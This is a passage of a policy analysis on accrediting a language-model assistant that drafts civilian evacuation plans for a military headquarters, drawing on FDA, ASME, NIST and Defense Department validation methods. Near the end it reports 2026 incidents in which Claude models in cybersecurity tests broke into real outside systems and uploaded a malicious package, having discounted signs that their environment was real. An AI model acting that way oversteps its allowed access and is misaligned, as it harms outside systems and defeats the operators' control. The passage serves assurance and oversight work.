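The statement limits who may use the model because the same draft is safer with some readers than with others. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. They argue that nobody could responsibly give it to a senior commander, who would lack the background to spot a missed indicator or an invented fact. The twelve officers can open the reports and find such mistakes if they have time.

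The decision needs its own line because the task alone does not determine how much harm a mistake can do. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), which describes the Department's first generative AI task force, warns that even a summary could have catastrophic effects if it contains invented facts and informs a senior decision in wartime. The task force, set up in August 2023, had orders to look for low-risk applications, and summarising sounds like one.

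A less obvious danger of using an assistant to draft options is that it may leave some out. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that such systems shape the range of choices before a human is involved. If all three drafts send the buses down the coast road, the officers may never consider the river. The commander would still make the final choice, but from a list that the assistant had narrowed. A reviewer therefore has to treat a missing option as a possible error, as well as looking for errors in what the assistant wrote.

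Excluding predictions is harder than the table suggests. Recommending a route through the city means assuming that nobody will block it, so a draft that recommends the northern bridge contains a forecast about the militia even if it doesn't mention them. The statement therefore requires the chief planner to enter the assumptions. If she writes that the militia will stay east of the river, the assistant plans on that basis and she is responsible for the guess. This solution is imperfect because she cannot anticipate every assumption that a plan might need.

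The assistant's output also fits the instruction awkwardly, because the instruction's examples do not include a proposal. A single page from the assistant mixes several kinds of claim. "The northern bridge is closed" is a fact that an officer can look up in a report. "The convoy needs four hours" is an estimate that he can recalculate. "Move the hospital patients first" is a proposal, and he can only judge whether it is sensible. The instruction's list of categories is not exhaustive, so whoever writes a statement of intended use can add these.

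### Accrediting the use and never the model

People disagree about whether a statement like this can make a general-purpose model fit for accreditation. The most established view is that officials should approve each use and never the model itself, and Instruction 5000.61 provides for no other kind of accreditation. Solomon applies similar reasoning to language models in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo. She writes that they are easy to redeploy from one mission to another, and that misuse is likely unless the military sets explicit decision rights, testing requirements and approval procedures for them.

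Approving a model for one stated use lets an official ignore most of what the model does. How well it writes poetry or answers chemistry questions has no bearing on the evacuation assistant. But the approval covers only that use. If the same headquarters later wants to use the model in responding to a flood, it needs a new statement of intended use and at least some new tests, even though the software is identical.

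Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for ethical uses of AI, doubts that the boundaries would hold. In remarks on the institute's site, she describes the guardrails on generative AI as easy to compromise, on purpose or by accident. She argues that companies that cannot guard their systems in benign cases are unlikely to do so in complex military operations. A statement of intended use specifies what officers should ask the model but doesn't change how it behaves.

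Her second objection is harder to meet by writing a better statement. In an interview about *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a report by her institute and the monitoring group Airwars, she said that militaries chain several AI systems together and that each passes its flaws on to the next, according to the AI Now Institute. An official who accredits each use separately could miss this. Suppose another language model wrote some of the 40 situation reports by summarising radio traffic, and one summary mentioned a bridge that does not exist. The evacuation assistant might cite every report correctly and still send buses there. The table above should probably require that a person wrote or checked each report, although an officer in a hurry may have no way to tell whether anyone did.

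### Requiring purpose-built systems

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) agree that officials can judge a system only against a particular application. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no standard test for vehicles in general. For the same reason, Khlaaf and Myers West reject general benchmarks, such as sets of puzzles, as evidence that a model is fit for command and control.

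Unlike Instruction 5000.61, Khlaaf and Myers West see general training as a hazard in itself. Engineers who make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one application, have to trace how faults in the system could cause harm. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI already poses an intractable number of risks because its behaviour is not deterministic, and that training for general tasks adds more ways to fail. A system trained only for military functions would have fewer ways to fail. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), concluded, partly for security reasons, that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation (general-purpose) models.

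Khlaaf went further in a 2026 statement about military decision support and autonomous weapons. She wrote that debates about human oversight distract from the real problem, which is that generative AI itself fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". That figure is of little use to an accrediting official, because accuracy depends on the task, and a model that is right half the time on one task may be almost always right on another. Khlaaf and Myers West also claimed that these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That claim is too strong, because current models solve many problems unlike any in that data.

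Their argument about failure modes still holds after these corrections. An assistant might draft 200 sound evacuation plans and then, in the next one, put a field hospital on the wrong bank of the river because two reports spelled a district's name differently. A better model would make such errors less often, but its developers still could not list the circumstances in which they happen, whereas the designers of a missile simulation know that it is least reliable near the speed of sound.

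One reply is that purpose-built systems have a poor record too. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few military models that deal with more than physics have ever been adequately validated. The services still use several large campaign models, which simulate whole wars, because they help structure decisions and challenge assumptions. Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to keep to its established standards, but it has often not met them for this kind of planning.

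A purpose-built replacement for the assistant may not be possible either. No army has enough old evacuation plans to train a language model from scratch, so a contractor would probably start with a general-purpose model and train it further, which would pass on many of its faults. Conventional route-planning software could do part of the job. It can calculate how many buses a road will carry, within limits that engineers can state and test, but it can't read a situation report. The best answer to Khlaaf and Myers West may be to divide the work. The language model would only extract facts from the reports into a fixed table for an officer to check, and ordinary software would calculate the routes. The drafts would be somewhat less imaginative, but the staff would have a much narrower use to accredit.

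### Fielding first and learning from use

Before GenAI.mil opened, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told DefenseScoop that he wanted to push AI directly to some or all of the Pentagon's 3 million users within weeks. He expected people to learn how to use the tools once they had them. His office also issues Instruction 5000.61, under which staff state the intended use of a model before relying on it.

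His reason, according to Annett and Giordano (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, is that the Department has historically deployed too little AI. The January 2026 strategy applies the same thinking to its lead projects, which must hold their first user demonstrations within six months. There is a good argument for this, since nobody at a headquarters can list in advance every use of a general-purpose model, and a staff that waits for a complete statement may never discover the best ones. Delay can also do harm in the example, because civilians may be under fire while the planners draft by hand.

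Michael told a conference in June 2026 that there was "risk in everything", but that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clearly written policies, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. He said he was talking about the average employee, not "the warfighters in Central Command". He compared the rules to those for a web browser, which people can also misuse. The comparison works for prohibited searches and confidential data. It works less well for mistakes, because a browser displays pages that somebody else wrote and usually shows where they came from, while a chatbot composes new text that may have no source.

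Learning from use also depends on users finding out when the model was wrong. The recipient of a routine memo will often notice a wrong date and write back. An evacuation gives much weaker feedback. It happens rarely, and late buses may have many causes. The staff also see the results of only one plan, so they would not learn that the two rejected drafts could have been disastrous. Exercises would teach more, because the organisers know where the bridges are and can run all three plans.

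Khlaaf answers Michael's side more bluntly. Commenting on the use of AI in planning air attacks on Iran, she called it very dangerous that speed "is somehow being sold to us as strategic" when the models are so inaccurate, in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute. She and Myers West had earlier criticised the Department for replacing its generative AI task force with a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation" while giving few details of how it would test anything. Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is somewhat unfair, because the strategy also requires data on mission effect, but adoption is much easier to count.

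Another national security memorandum from President Trump makes it difficult to put off stating a use for long. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract, and that AI must be reliable enough to perform as required and robust enough to keep working outside expected conditions. A contracting officer cannot apply either test until somebody has written down what the Department requires and which conditions it expects.

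For the evacuation assistant, approving the use seems the most workable of the three approaches, provided that the headquarters borrows from the other two. It could let officers experiment freely during exercises and base the statement of intended use on what they found useful. It could also use conventional software for every calculation that does not need a language model. Where nobody can check the output before acting on it, Khlaaf and Myers West have the stronger case, and a careful statement would not make the use acceptable.

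### New requests in an open text box

Even a good statement of intended use starts to go out of date once people use the assistant. On the first day, an officer asks it for three courses of action, as the statement intends. On the second, she asks which is fastest, and on the third, whether the militia is likely to hold the bridge. A week later, a colleague pastes in reports about an earthquake in another city. Each request looks like a small, reasonable step from the last, and the assistant answers them all with the same confidence. By then the headquarters is using it to rank options, forecast an enemy's behaviour and plan a different kind of operation, none of which the tests covered.

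Whole organisations drift in the same way. In June 2026 officials were boasting of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Less than three weeks after Michael's remark about the average employee, Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, described a task force that had already placed technical experts in operational units to help them use the portal. The task force was streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, which are combat formations. Their paperwork may be as routine as anyone else's, but the portal is now much closer to operational planning.

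When a system works well, there is pressure to use it for more purposes. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper on wider uses of AI in military decisions (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Vincent now describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and intelligence fusion. Deliberately expanding a system's use is not a problem if somebody rewrites the statement of intended use and repeats the tests. That requires an identifiable owner, but in November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme.

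Restricting the interface can slow the drift. The developers of the evacuation assistant could replace the text box with a form that has a place to attach reports, a list of constraints and one button that produces three drafts. An officer then has nowhere obvious to ask about the militia. She could still type the question into the list of constraints, unless the developers replace that list with menus of roads and vehicles. But the menus may have no entry for a hospital whose patients cannot sit upright on a bus. The developers have to decide how much of the model's flexibility to give up, even though it was the main reason for choosing a general-purpose model.

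A form also controls only one window on the officer's screen. She may have GenAI.mil open in another, where she can paste the same reports and ask whatever she likes. The headquarters therefore needs a rule about the plan as well as the software, for example that no fact or forecast in the plan may come from an unaccredited tool.

Usage logs record what the officers actually ask. Solomon proposes that in a crisis an official ranked lieutenant colonel or higher should approve a language model's output before anyone acts on it, and record the prompt, the output and a brief justification. The evacuation cell could manage this. If its twelve officers each send 15 requests a day, a reviewer who spends a minute on each request can read all 180 in three hours. She could refuse requests that fall outside the statement of intended use or, if the officers keep asking which option is fastest, propose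 testing the model for that use. Software can also flag some out-of-scope requests.

This does not scale to GenAI.mil. If half a million near-daily users each sent ten requests a day, reviewing all 5 million at the same pace would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. Oliverio reported that the Department's office for responsible AI had three people in February. Reviewers could instead read a random sample. A sample of 300 requests would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any use that makes up 1% of the traffic (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), but they would almost certainly miss ten requests from a single headquarters asking where an enemy would attack.

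Logs of requests also don't record what happens after an officer copies the answer. An officer might properly request a draft as a starting point for the cell, and an hour later it might be on the commander's slides as the recommended plan. The log would show an ordinary request within the statement of intended use. To catch this, the reviewer would have to compare the drafts with the briefings or ask the officers how they used the drafts.

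## Deciding how much evidence the use requires

Once the headquarters has written down the intended use, it must decide how much evidence it needs before relying on the evacuation assistant. The assistant helps to move 20,000 people, so five trial runs on a quiet afternoon would be too few. A tool that drafts the canteen menu would not need a two-year test programme. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense wants verification and accreditation to be "balanced with the importance, risk, and impacts" of using a model's results.

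The instruction doesn't provide a scale for measuring risk or a rule for deciding how much evidence a given level of risk requires. Every accreditation file must list the acceptance criteria, which each component has to write itself.

The instruction recommends considering, as supporting evidence, how long people have used a model and how it did in earlier reviews. This helps a great deal with a missile simulation that has been in use for twenty years. A general-purpose model may have a million users, but nobody has recorded how often it was right, and a new version may behave differently anyway. The instruction also suggests estimating uncertainty, whether it comes from inherent variability or from lack of knowledge. Running the assistant fifty times on the same reports would measure the variability, but not how well the assistant handles a type of report that nobody has tried.

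### Influence and consequence

Engineers who simulate medical devices had the same difficulty. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, disagreement over how much evidence was enough to validate a model held back the use of simulation, particularly with regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore worked with device makers and software companies on a common method, which ASME published in 2018 as the V&V 40 standard. ASME's *Modeling and Simulation* gives the standard's principle, which is that a model's credibility should match how far people rely on it as evidence.

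The user of the standard first states the question and the model's role in answering it, then rates two factors. Influence is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, and consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong. Together they make up the risk, which determines how demanding the validation must be. CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, uses the same two factors.

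Slides on the IMAG wiki, a site for researchers who model biological systems, give the example of simulating blood flow through a heart valve or pump to predict clots and damage to the blood. If a company also tests the pump with real blood in a laboratory, the simulation has little influence, because those tests would probably reveal a bad design. If the company skips the tests, the simulation's influence is high. The consequence is the same in both cases, since a clot can kill the patient. The company might compare the simulation with one pump at one speed for the low-influence use, but it might need several pumps across the whole range of speeds for the high-influence use, with the measurement error worked out for each.

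A company that cannot produce the required evidence may have to redefine what it uses the model for, according to the slides. Redefining the use changes the risk, and therefore the evidence required.

The method ranks uses by risk but does not convert a rank into an acceptable error rate. In *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, Barna Szabó, who writes for an engineering software firm, makes this complaint about the ASME standards and similar ones from NASA. He argues that they assess whether engineers carried out the right activities, but not whether the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. His criticism is a little harsh, because a user of V&V 40 can choose a strict accuracy threshold, but he is right that somebody has to choose it.

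### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The FDA extended the method to AI in draft guidance for drug companies. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The agency credits V&V 40 for the ideas behind the first three of its seven steps, and acknowledges that ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models.

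One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to identify people at low risk, who could go home.

Step 1 is to define the question, in this case which participants do not need to stay. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model predicts each participant's risk of the reaction from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and this prediction is the only basis for the decision. Step 3 is to rate the risk of using the model, which is high here. Influence is high because the decision depends on the model alone, and consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment.

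In the agency's other example, AI inspects images of vials to see whether each contains the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium. The FDA judges consequence regardless of how anyone uses the model, so an extra check can lower only the model's influence.

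In step 4, the company plans how to establish that the model is credible. It describes the model, the data used to develop it and how it will test the model. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example from a different clinical trial, and every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA may ask for anything from very little of this for a low-risk model to all of it and more for a high-risk one.

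The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, including any departures from the plan. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use.

The FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models, but it gives no figures. Its examples also stop after step 3, so they don't show what evidence would satisfy the agency that the first model is safe to use.

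In late June 2026 FDA still marked the guidance as a draft and not for implementation, and no final version appears to have been issued since. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported that the agency had lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told her it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI efforts.

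In August 2026, a different part of FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not commit the agency to anything. DHInsights quotes its warning that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. The paper proposes two scales for risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes them as what the device does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and the consequence of relying on a wrong output. These scales are close to those in V&V 40, with autonomy in place of influence. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice for the agency.

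### What a headquarters can borrow

The FDA's draft is probably the closest existing example of simulation practice adapted to AI, and much of it would work for the evacuation assistant. The FDA's "context of use" is nearly the same as the Department's "specific intended use". Independent test data, confidence intervals, joint testing of people and software, and the list of remedies for a model that falls short are as useful to a planning staff as to a drug company. The draft excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient, such as drafting a regulatory submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study. With a similar exclusion, the Department would not have to assess most uses of GenAI.mil for routine paperwork.

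A military version would lack the outside regulator. A drug company has to persuade the FDA, which encourages it to discuss the risk rating before testing begins. At a headquarters, the commander who wants the assistant may also appoint the person who rates its risk and approves it. The rating should depend on how officers actually check the output, though it will be tempting to call the assistant's influence low simply because they do. The vial manufacturer physically measures a sample from each batch, whereas an officer may only glance at a page at three in the morning.

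The FDA also expects a company to describe the data used to train its model, including any pre-trained model it started from. A headquarters that uses a commercial model usually can't do this, because vendors seldom disclose their training data in detail. A master file might help, because it lets a supplier give the regulator confidential information that a customer can rely on without seeing it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists "foundation model device master files" among the subjects of the 26 questions in the agency's newer paper. The Department could ask vendors for something similar, so that each headquarters wouldn't have to negotiate separately for the same facts.

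The performance measures transfer less well. Most of those the FDA lists suit a model that sorts cases into categories, where someone can later establish the right answer, such as whether a participant had the reaction. An evacuation plan has no single right answer to check against, so the headquarters needs to define an error that reviewers can recognise by reading the plan. Unlike a drug trial, war also involves an opponent who might try to mislead the model, for example a militia that plants a false report about a bridge.

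### Frameworks written for AI in general

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. To follow it, the headquarters would assign responsibility for the assistant, describe its setting, decide how much risk to tolerate, test it in conditions similar to actual use, and decide whether to go ahead. NIST deliberately leaves the tolerable level of risk to the user.

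NIST's Generative AI Profile of 2024 lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is confabulation, its term for confidently presented false content. Its suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a model's output, which suits an assistant that must cite a report for every fact. A NIST draft from early 2026 on automated benchmark evaluations gives advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It would help the testers report an error rate properly, but not decide which error rate is acceptable.

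The Department of Defense's AI office has a Responsible AI Toolkit, which takes a project team through questions and tools from design to use, and a later version for generative AI. The office has also written test and evaluation frameworks that focus on the model, its integration with other systems, its use by people, and its performance in operations. The Department's guidebook on developmental testing has a section on these frameworks, but it leaves generative AI and fuller treatment of VV&A for data and models to future releases.

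Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Unlike the NIST framework, it binds the ministry's own teams. They must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. A British headquarters would therefore know better than an American one who must approve the assistant, but it would have no clearer idea of how many bad drafts are acceptable.

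NATO offers less so far. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATO's revised AI strategy calls for an Alliance-wide capability for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The alliance has also adopted principles of responsible use, including reliability. A multinational headquarters could cite that principle but would need to write its own test for reliability.

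None of these frameworks sets a numerical pass mark for a tool like the assistant. In practice, they differ in whether they require someone else to set one.

| Framework | What it would ask of the evacuation headquarters | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.61 | State the use, list acceptance criteria, record the results and the decision | Required, but the component chooses it |
| ASME V&V 40 | Rate influence and consequence, and match the validation to the risk | Required, but the user chooses it |
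| FDA draft guidance | Follow seven steps, with stricter criteria for higher risk | Expected. The company proposes it and the agency can object |
| NIST framework and profile | Decide on a tolerance for risk, measure performance, check citations | Left to the user, and the whole framework is voluntary |
| Department AI office toolkits | Work through questions and tests covering the model, its users and its operation | Process only |
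| JSP 936 | Assess risks throughout the system's life and obtain approval at the right level | Process only |
| NATO strategy and principles | Show that the use is reliable and responsible | Process only |

The numbers are missing for a good reason. A single figure for all uses of AI would make no sense, because a 5% error rate might be excellent for brainstorming and disastrous for drug doses. Section 1533 will require the Department to match its assessments to risk. The section could usefully also require every applicant to state a figure, even if it does not prescribe one.

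### Rating the evacuation assistant

The result depends on how the headquarters words the question. A wrong answer to "Which options should the cell develop in detail?" seems to waste only a few hours of planning, while a wrong answer to "How should we move 20,000 civilians out of the city?" could kill hundreds of people. The second wording is better because the drafts serve that decision and an early mistake can remain in the final plan, so the consequence is high.

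The assistant's influence is harder to rate. The officers check each cited fact, recalculate travel times and develop the plans themselves, and the commander chooses later, all of which reduces its influence. But the officers start from the assistant's three drafts, and checking those drafts will not reveal a route that it left out. A rating of "medium" seems fair.

High consequence with medium influence falls between the two examples that the FDA rated medium and high risk. The headquarters should rate the risk as high, because a tired staff will first drop the checks that limit the assistant's influence. It could lower the risk by having two officers draft one option by hand before they see the assistant's options. That would give the cell an independent source of ideas but use up some of the time the assistant saves.

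### At most 5%, with 95% confidence

For a use with this rating, the headquarters needs a criterion strict enough to protect civilians and practical enough to test. In the rest of this example, testing must show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of drafts contain a critical error. A draft contains a critical error if it breaks a stated constraint or relies on a fact absent from the reports, but not if it merely has an awkward sentence. Examples of critical errors are sending 300 people to a pier that no report mentions and planning for 90 hours when the limit is 72.

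The 5% is a limit on how often the assistant makes critical errors, and the 95% means that an assistant with a true error rate above that limit must have no more than one chance in twenty of passing the test. Suppose testers find three critical errors in 100 drafts. The observed rate is 3%, but an assistant with a true rate of 6% or 7% could produce the same result by luck. The upper confidence limit is about 7.6%, so the assistant fails the test even though its observed rate is below 5%.

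The 5% figure is a judgment, best examined through its consequences for the staff. If the cell plans every 12 hours for three days, it will run the assistant six times and receive 18 drafts. At an error rate of 5%, it should expect about one draft with a critical error (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). That would be intolerable if the drafts went straight to the bus drivers. If officers catch four out of five such errors, the expected number that gets past them falls to 0.18, or roughly one for every five or six evacuations. Detailed planning should catch some of the rest. The four-out-of-five figure is invented, and the headquarters would have to measure the actual rate.

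A limit of 1% would be safer, but testing it would take about five times as many drafts, each of which a qualified person must read. A limit of 20% would be easy to test but probably useless, because officers might do better to write their own drafts if one in five contained a critical error. A limit of 5% is a defensible compromise for early drafts that people check, though it would be far too lax for orders.

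The criterion also misses some failures. A draft that ignores the river may break no constraint and invent no facts, and a plan can be too vague to contain errors. The headquarters needs at least one more criterion to measure usefulness, for example that experienced planners find an option worth developing in nine runs out of ten. It should set all these limits before it sees any results, because staff who see an assistant score 7% may be tempted to decide that 8% is acceptable.

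### A fixed limit or the staff's own error rate

Some would object that the fair standard is the error rate of the staff working without the assistant, rather than a fixed 5%, because tired people also make mistakes. On this view, if officers working by hand make critical errors in 12% of their drafts, rejecting an assistant that makes them in 6% would put civilians in more danger.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes assessing a generative device's competency, an approach the agency says was inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* also reports the comparison with how clinicians are credentialed. Examiners test a doctor on a sample of cases, not every possible patient, and hospitals keep monitoring the doctor's work afterwards.

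Comparing staff with an AI assistant on the same cases also has a technical advantage. Whether an assistant meets a fixed error rate depends on how hard the test is, and a tester can make any assistant look good by using short, consistent reports. If the staff work from the same reports, easy cases will improve their results as well, so the comparison remains informative.

But the analogy with a doctor's examination is limited. Examiners can infer a lot from a few cases because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can treat pneumonia, for example, will rarely forget which patient she is treating, but a language model may handle a difficult plan well and still get a simple detail wrong. Officers also make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may notice them, whereas copies of one model share the same faults.

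The human error rate may also be unknown. To measure it, the headquarters would have to give its officers the same test reports, let them draft by hand, and have reviewers score the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. This is worth doing, but it takes time from the people the assistant is supposed to relieve. If the staff made critical errors in 30% of drafts, an assistant with a rate of 25% would pass a standard based only on human performance, but the sensible response would be to fix the planning process before automating it.

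A fixed limit is better as the pass mark, because everyone can know it in advance and apply it to each new version of the assistant. The headquarters should still compare officers using the assistant with officers working alone on at least some of the same cases, since nobody intends to let it plan by itself. If officers do worse with it, the accreditation authority should refuse approval even if the assistant meets the 5% limit. If the assistant misses the limit but officers clearly do better with it, there is a case for approving it in an emergency. The authority should then record the measured error rate and the reason for accepting it, and keep the 5% limit for the next version.

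## Verifying the system: fixing the version and checking its parts

The headquarters has stated a use for its evacuation assistant and set a 5% limit on critical errors. Before it counts any errors, it has to know exactly which system it is testing and whether the developers built it as they describe. For a missile simulation, this is routine engineering. If the code doesn't match the specification, an engineer can find the line responsible.

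### No specification for the weights

A large language model may contain hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody has written down what any of them should be. In the first stage of training, software takes a piece of text, looks up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens)

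The formula is exact, but it specifies how to train the model and doesn't mention bridges. A training run can follow it perfectly and still produce a model that invents a bridge. Later training on examples and feedback doesn't produce a rule that an engineer could compare with the weights either.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) draws the same contrast between conventional systems, whose decision logic people code by hand, and AI systems, which derive theirs from patterns in training data. The manual warns testers that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Even a complete description of the training would therefore not determine how the finished model behaves.

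Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as admitting when they don't know something. A tester can check a model against such a description only by asking it questions and judging the answers, which is already a test of its behaviour. An engineer can, however, verify that the weights are the right ones by computing a checksum, a short string derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the supplier's. Changing a single weight would change the checksum. A match therefore proves that the file is the one the supplier released, but it doesn't show how well the model plans an evacuation.

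### The configuration record

Most of the assistant lies outside the model's weights, in its instructions, reference documents, tools, settings and filters. Together with the model version, these make up its configuration. An engineer can check nearly all of the configuration item by item, as long as someone has recorded what each item should be.

A record of the system being verified needs to give the version as well as the product name, because a name like "Claude" can cover versions with different safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and found that it refused some prompts. National security agencies had a separate version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the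 Department, says that the commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the safeguard on Claude Gov only records risk scores and cannot affect the model's behaviour.

For simulations used in operational tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires a version control plan. It does not list what the plan should contain for a language model. A record for the evacuation assistant might look like this, with invented values:

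| Item | Recorded value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's exact version number, with automatic updates off | Compare the checksum of the weights with the supplier's |
| Number format | Weights rounded to 8 bits | Read the server's settings |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.3, at most 2,500 words per run | Read the settings logged in a trial run |
| Instructions | Version 14, 900 words | Compare checksums |
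| Reference documents | Evacuation handbook and registers of roads, bridges, piers and vehicles, each with its edition date | Compare checksums, then search for a phrase from each document |
| Retrieval | Keyword search that returns the best eight passages of 300 words | Run searches with known answers |
| Tools | Read the attached reports, search the reference documents, run route calculator 2.3 | Attempt other actions from the assistant's account |
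| Filters | Refuse more than 40 reports, reports over 24 hours old, and drafts that cite a missing report | Submit cases on both sides of each limit |
| Interface | Form with attachments, a list of constraints and one button | Compare with the approved design |
| Connections | Model server and report database only | Try to reach outside addresses |
| Logging | Every input, retrieved passage, draft and version number, with the time | Rebuild a trial run from the log |

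The number format of a model's weights is easy to overlook. Operators often round the weights so the model runs on cheaper hardware, which makes it a slightly different model. Manual 5000.101 has testers consider the effects of such compression when a model moves between platforms.

The first check in the table works only if the headquarters or its contractor holds the weights. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the engineer sees only the version number those servers report, and has to rely on the supplier's contractual promise not to change anything in the system without changing that number.

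### A new edition of the bridge register

Suppose the register lists a limit of 15 tonnes for the northern bridge, and a full coach weighs 18 tonnes. The chief planner has entered a constraint that all vehicles must stay within weight limits. In the tests, the search finds the passage that states the limit, and the assistant sends the coaches over the southern bridge.

A month later, a clerk installs a new edition of the register. It is correct and more complete, with a 20-page annex on repairs that mentions the northern bridge dozens of times. The search still returns the top eight passages, but all eight now come from the annex, and the passage with the weight limit ranks ninth. The assistant therefore doesn't receive the weight limit and sends the coaches over the northern bridge.

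The draft contains a critical error even though the model is the same, the search works as specified and the register has no mistakes. The earlier tests measured the system with the old edition, so their error rate may not hold for the new one. If each of the eleven items in the record had just two versions, there would be 2,048 possible configurations (2^11), and the headquarters would have tested one of them.

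The register needs updating because roads and bridges change. The headquarters can put fast-changing facts, such as a bridge that collapsed that morning, into the situation reports. These reports are inputs that differ in every run, and the tests can include a wide variety of them. The reference documents then hold only what changes slowly, and each new edition gets a new entry in the record and a decision about how much to retest.

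### Checking the conventional parts

Retrieval, tool permissions, filters and logging are ordinary software with specifications, so an engineer can verify them much as she would verify a missile simulation. To test retrieval, she might write 100 searches with known correct passages and count how often the correct one is among the eight passages retrieved. She should also confirm that the old edition of the register is no longer in the index. Verifying retrieval is harder if the search uses a second neural network to match passages by meaning, as many products do. That network has no specification of behaviour either, which is one reason to choose keyword search where it works well enough.

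To check permissions, she logs in with the assistant's own account and tries things it should not be able to do, such as deleting a report or sending an email. Asking the assistant whether it can send email isn't a reliable test, since it may be wrong about its own tools. To check the filters, she submits 40 reports and then 41, or one report that is 23 hours old and another that is 25. When a draft cites report 17, a filter can confirm that the report exists but not that it supports the claim, so the officers still have to check that.

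The engineer checks the log just as carefully, because reviewers will later depend on it to investigate mistakes. The engineer tries to reconstruct a trial run, including the passages the search returned, from the log alone. If the log had left out those passages, nobody could have discovered why the coaches went over the wrong bridge.

Parts that work separately can still fail together. For example, the route calculator might give travel times in minutes when the model has been instructed to expect hours. Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 describes structural validation, in which testers break a simulation into parts and validate each part and every connection between them. The manual suggests this method where testers cannot collect enough live data on the whole simulation. It suits the assistant well up to the point where the model reads the other parts' output, and from there only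 tests of the whole system are sufficient.

### Connections that nobody had checked

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

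The configuration was wrong, and the models' behavior did not compensate for the error. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the internet connection before any model ran.

Telling the assistant in its instructions that it has no access to outside systems does not block access. An engineer has to close the connections on the network itself, then test whether the assistant's server can still reach outside systems by web, email or file transfer. She should repeat the tests after maintenance, since a technician can change a firewall rule without changing the assistant.

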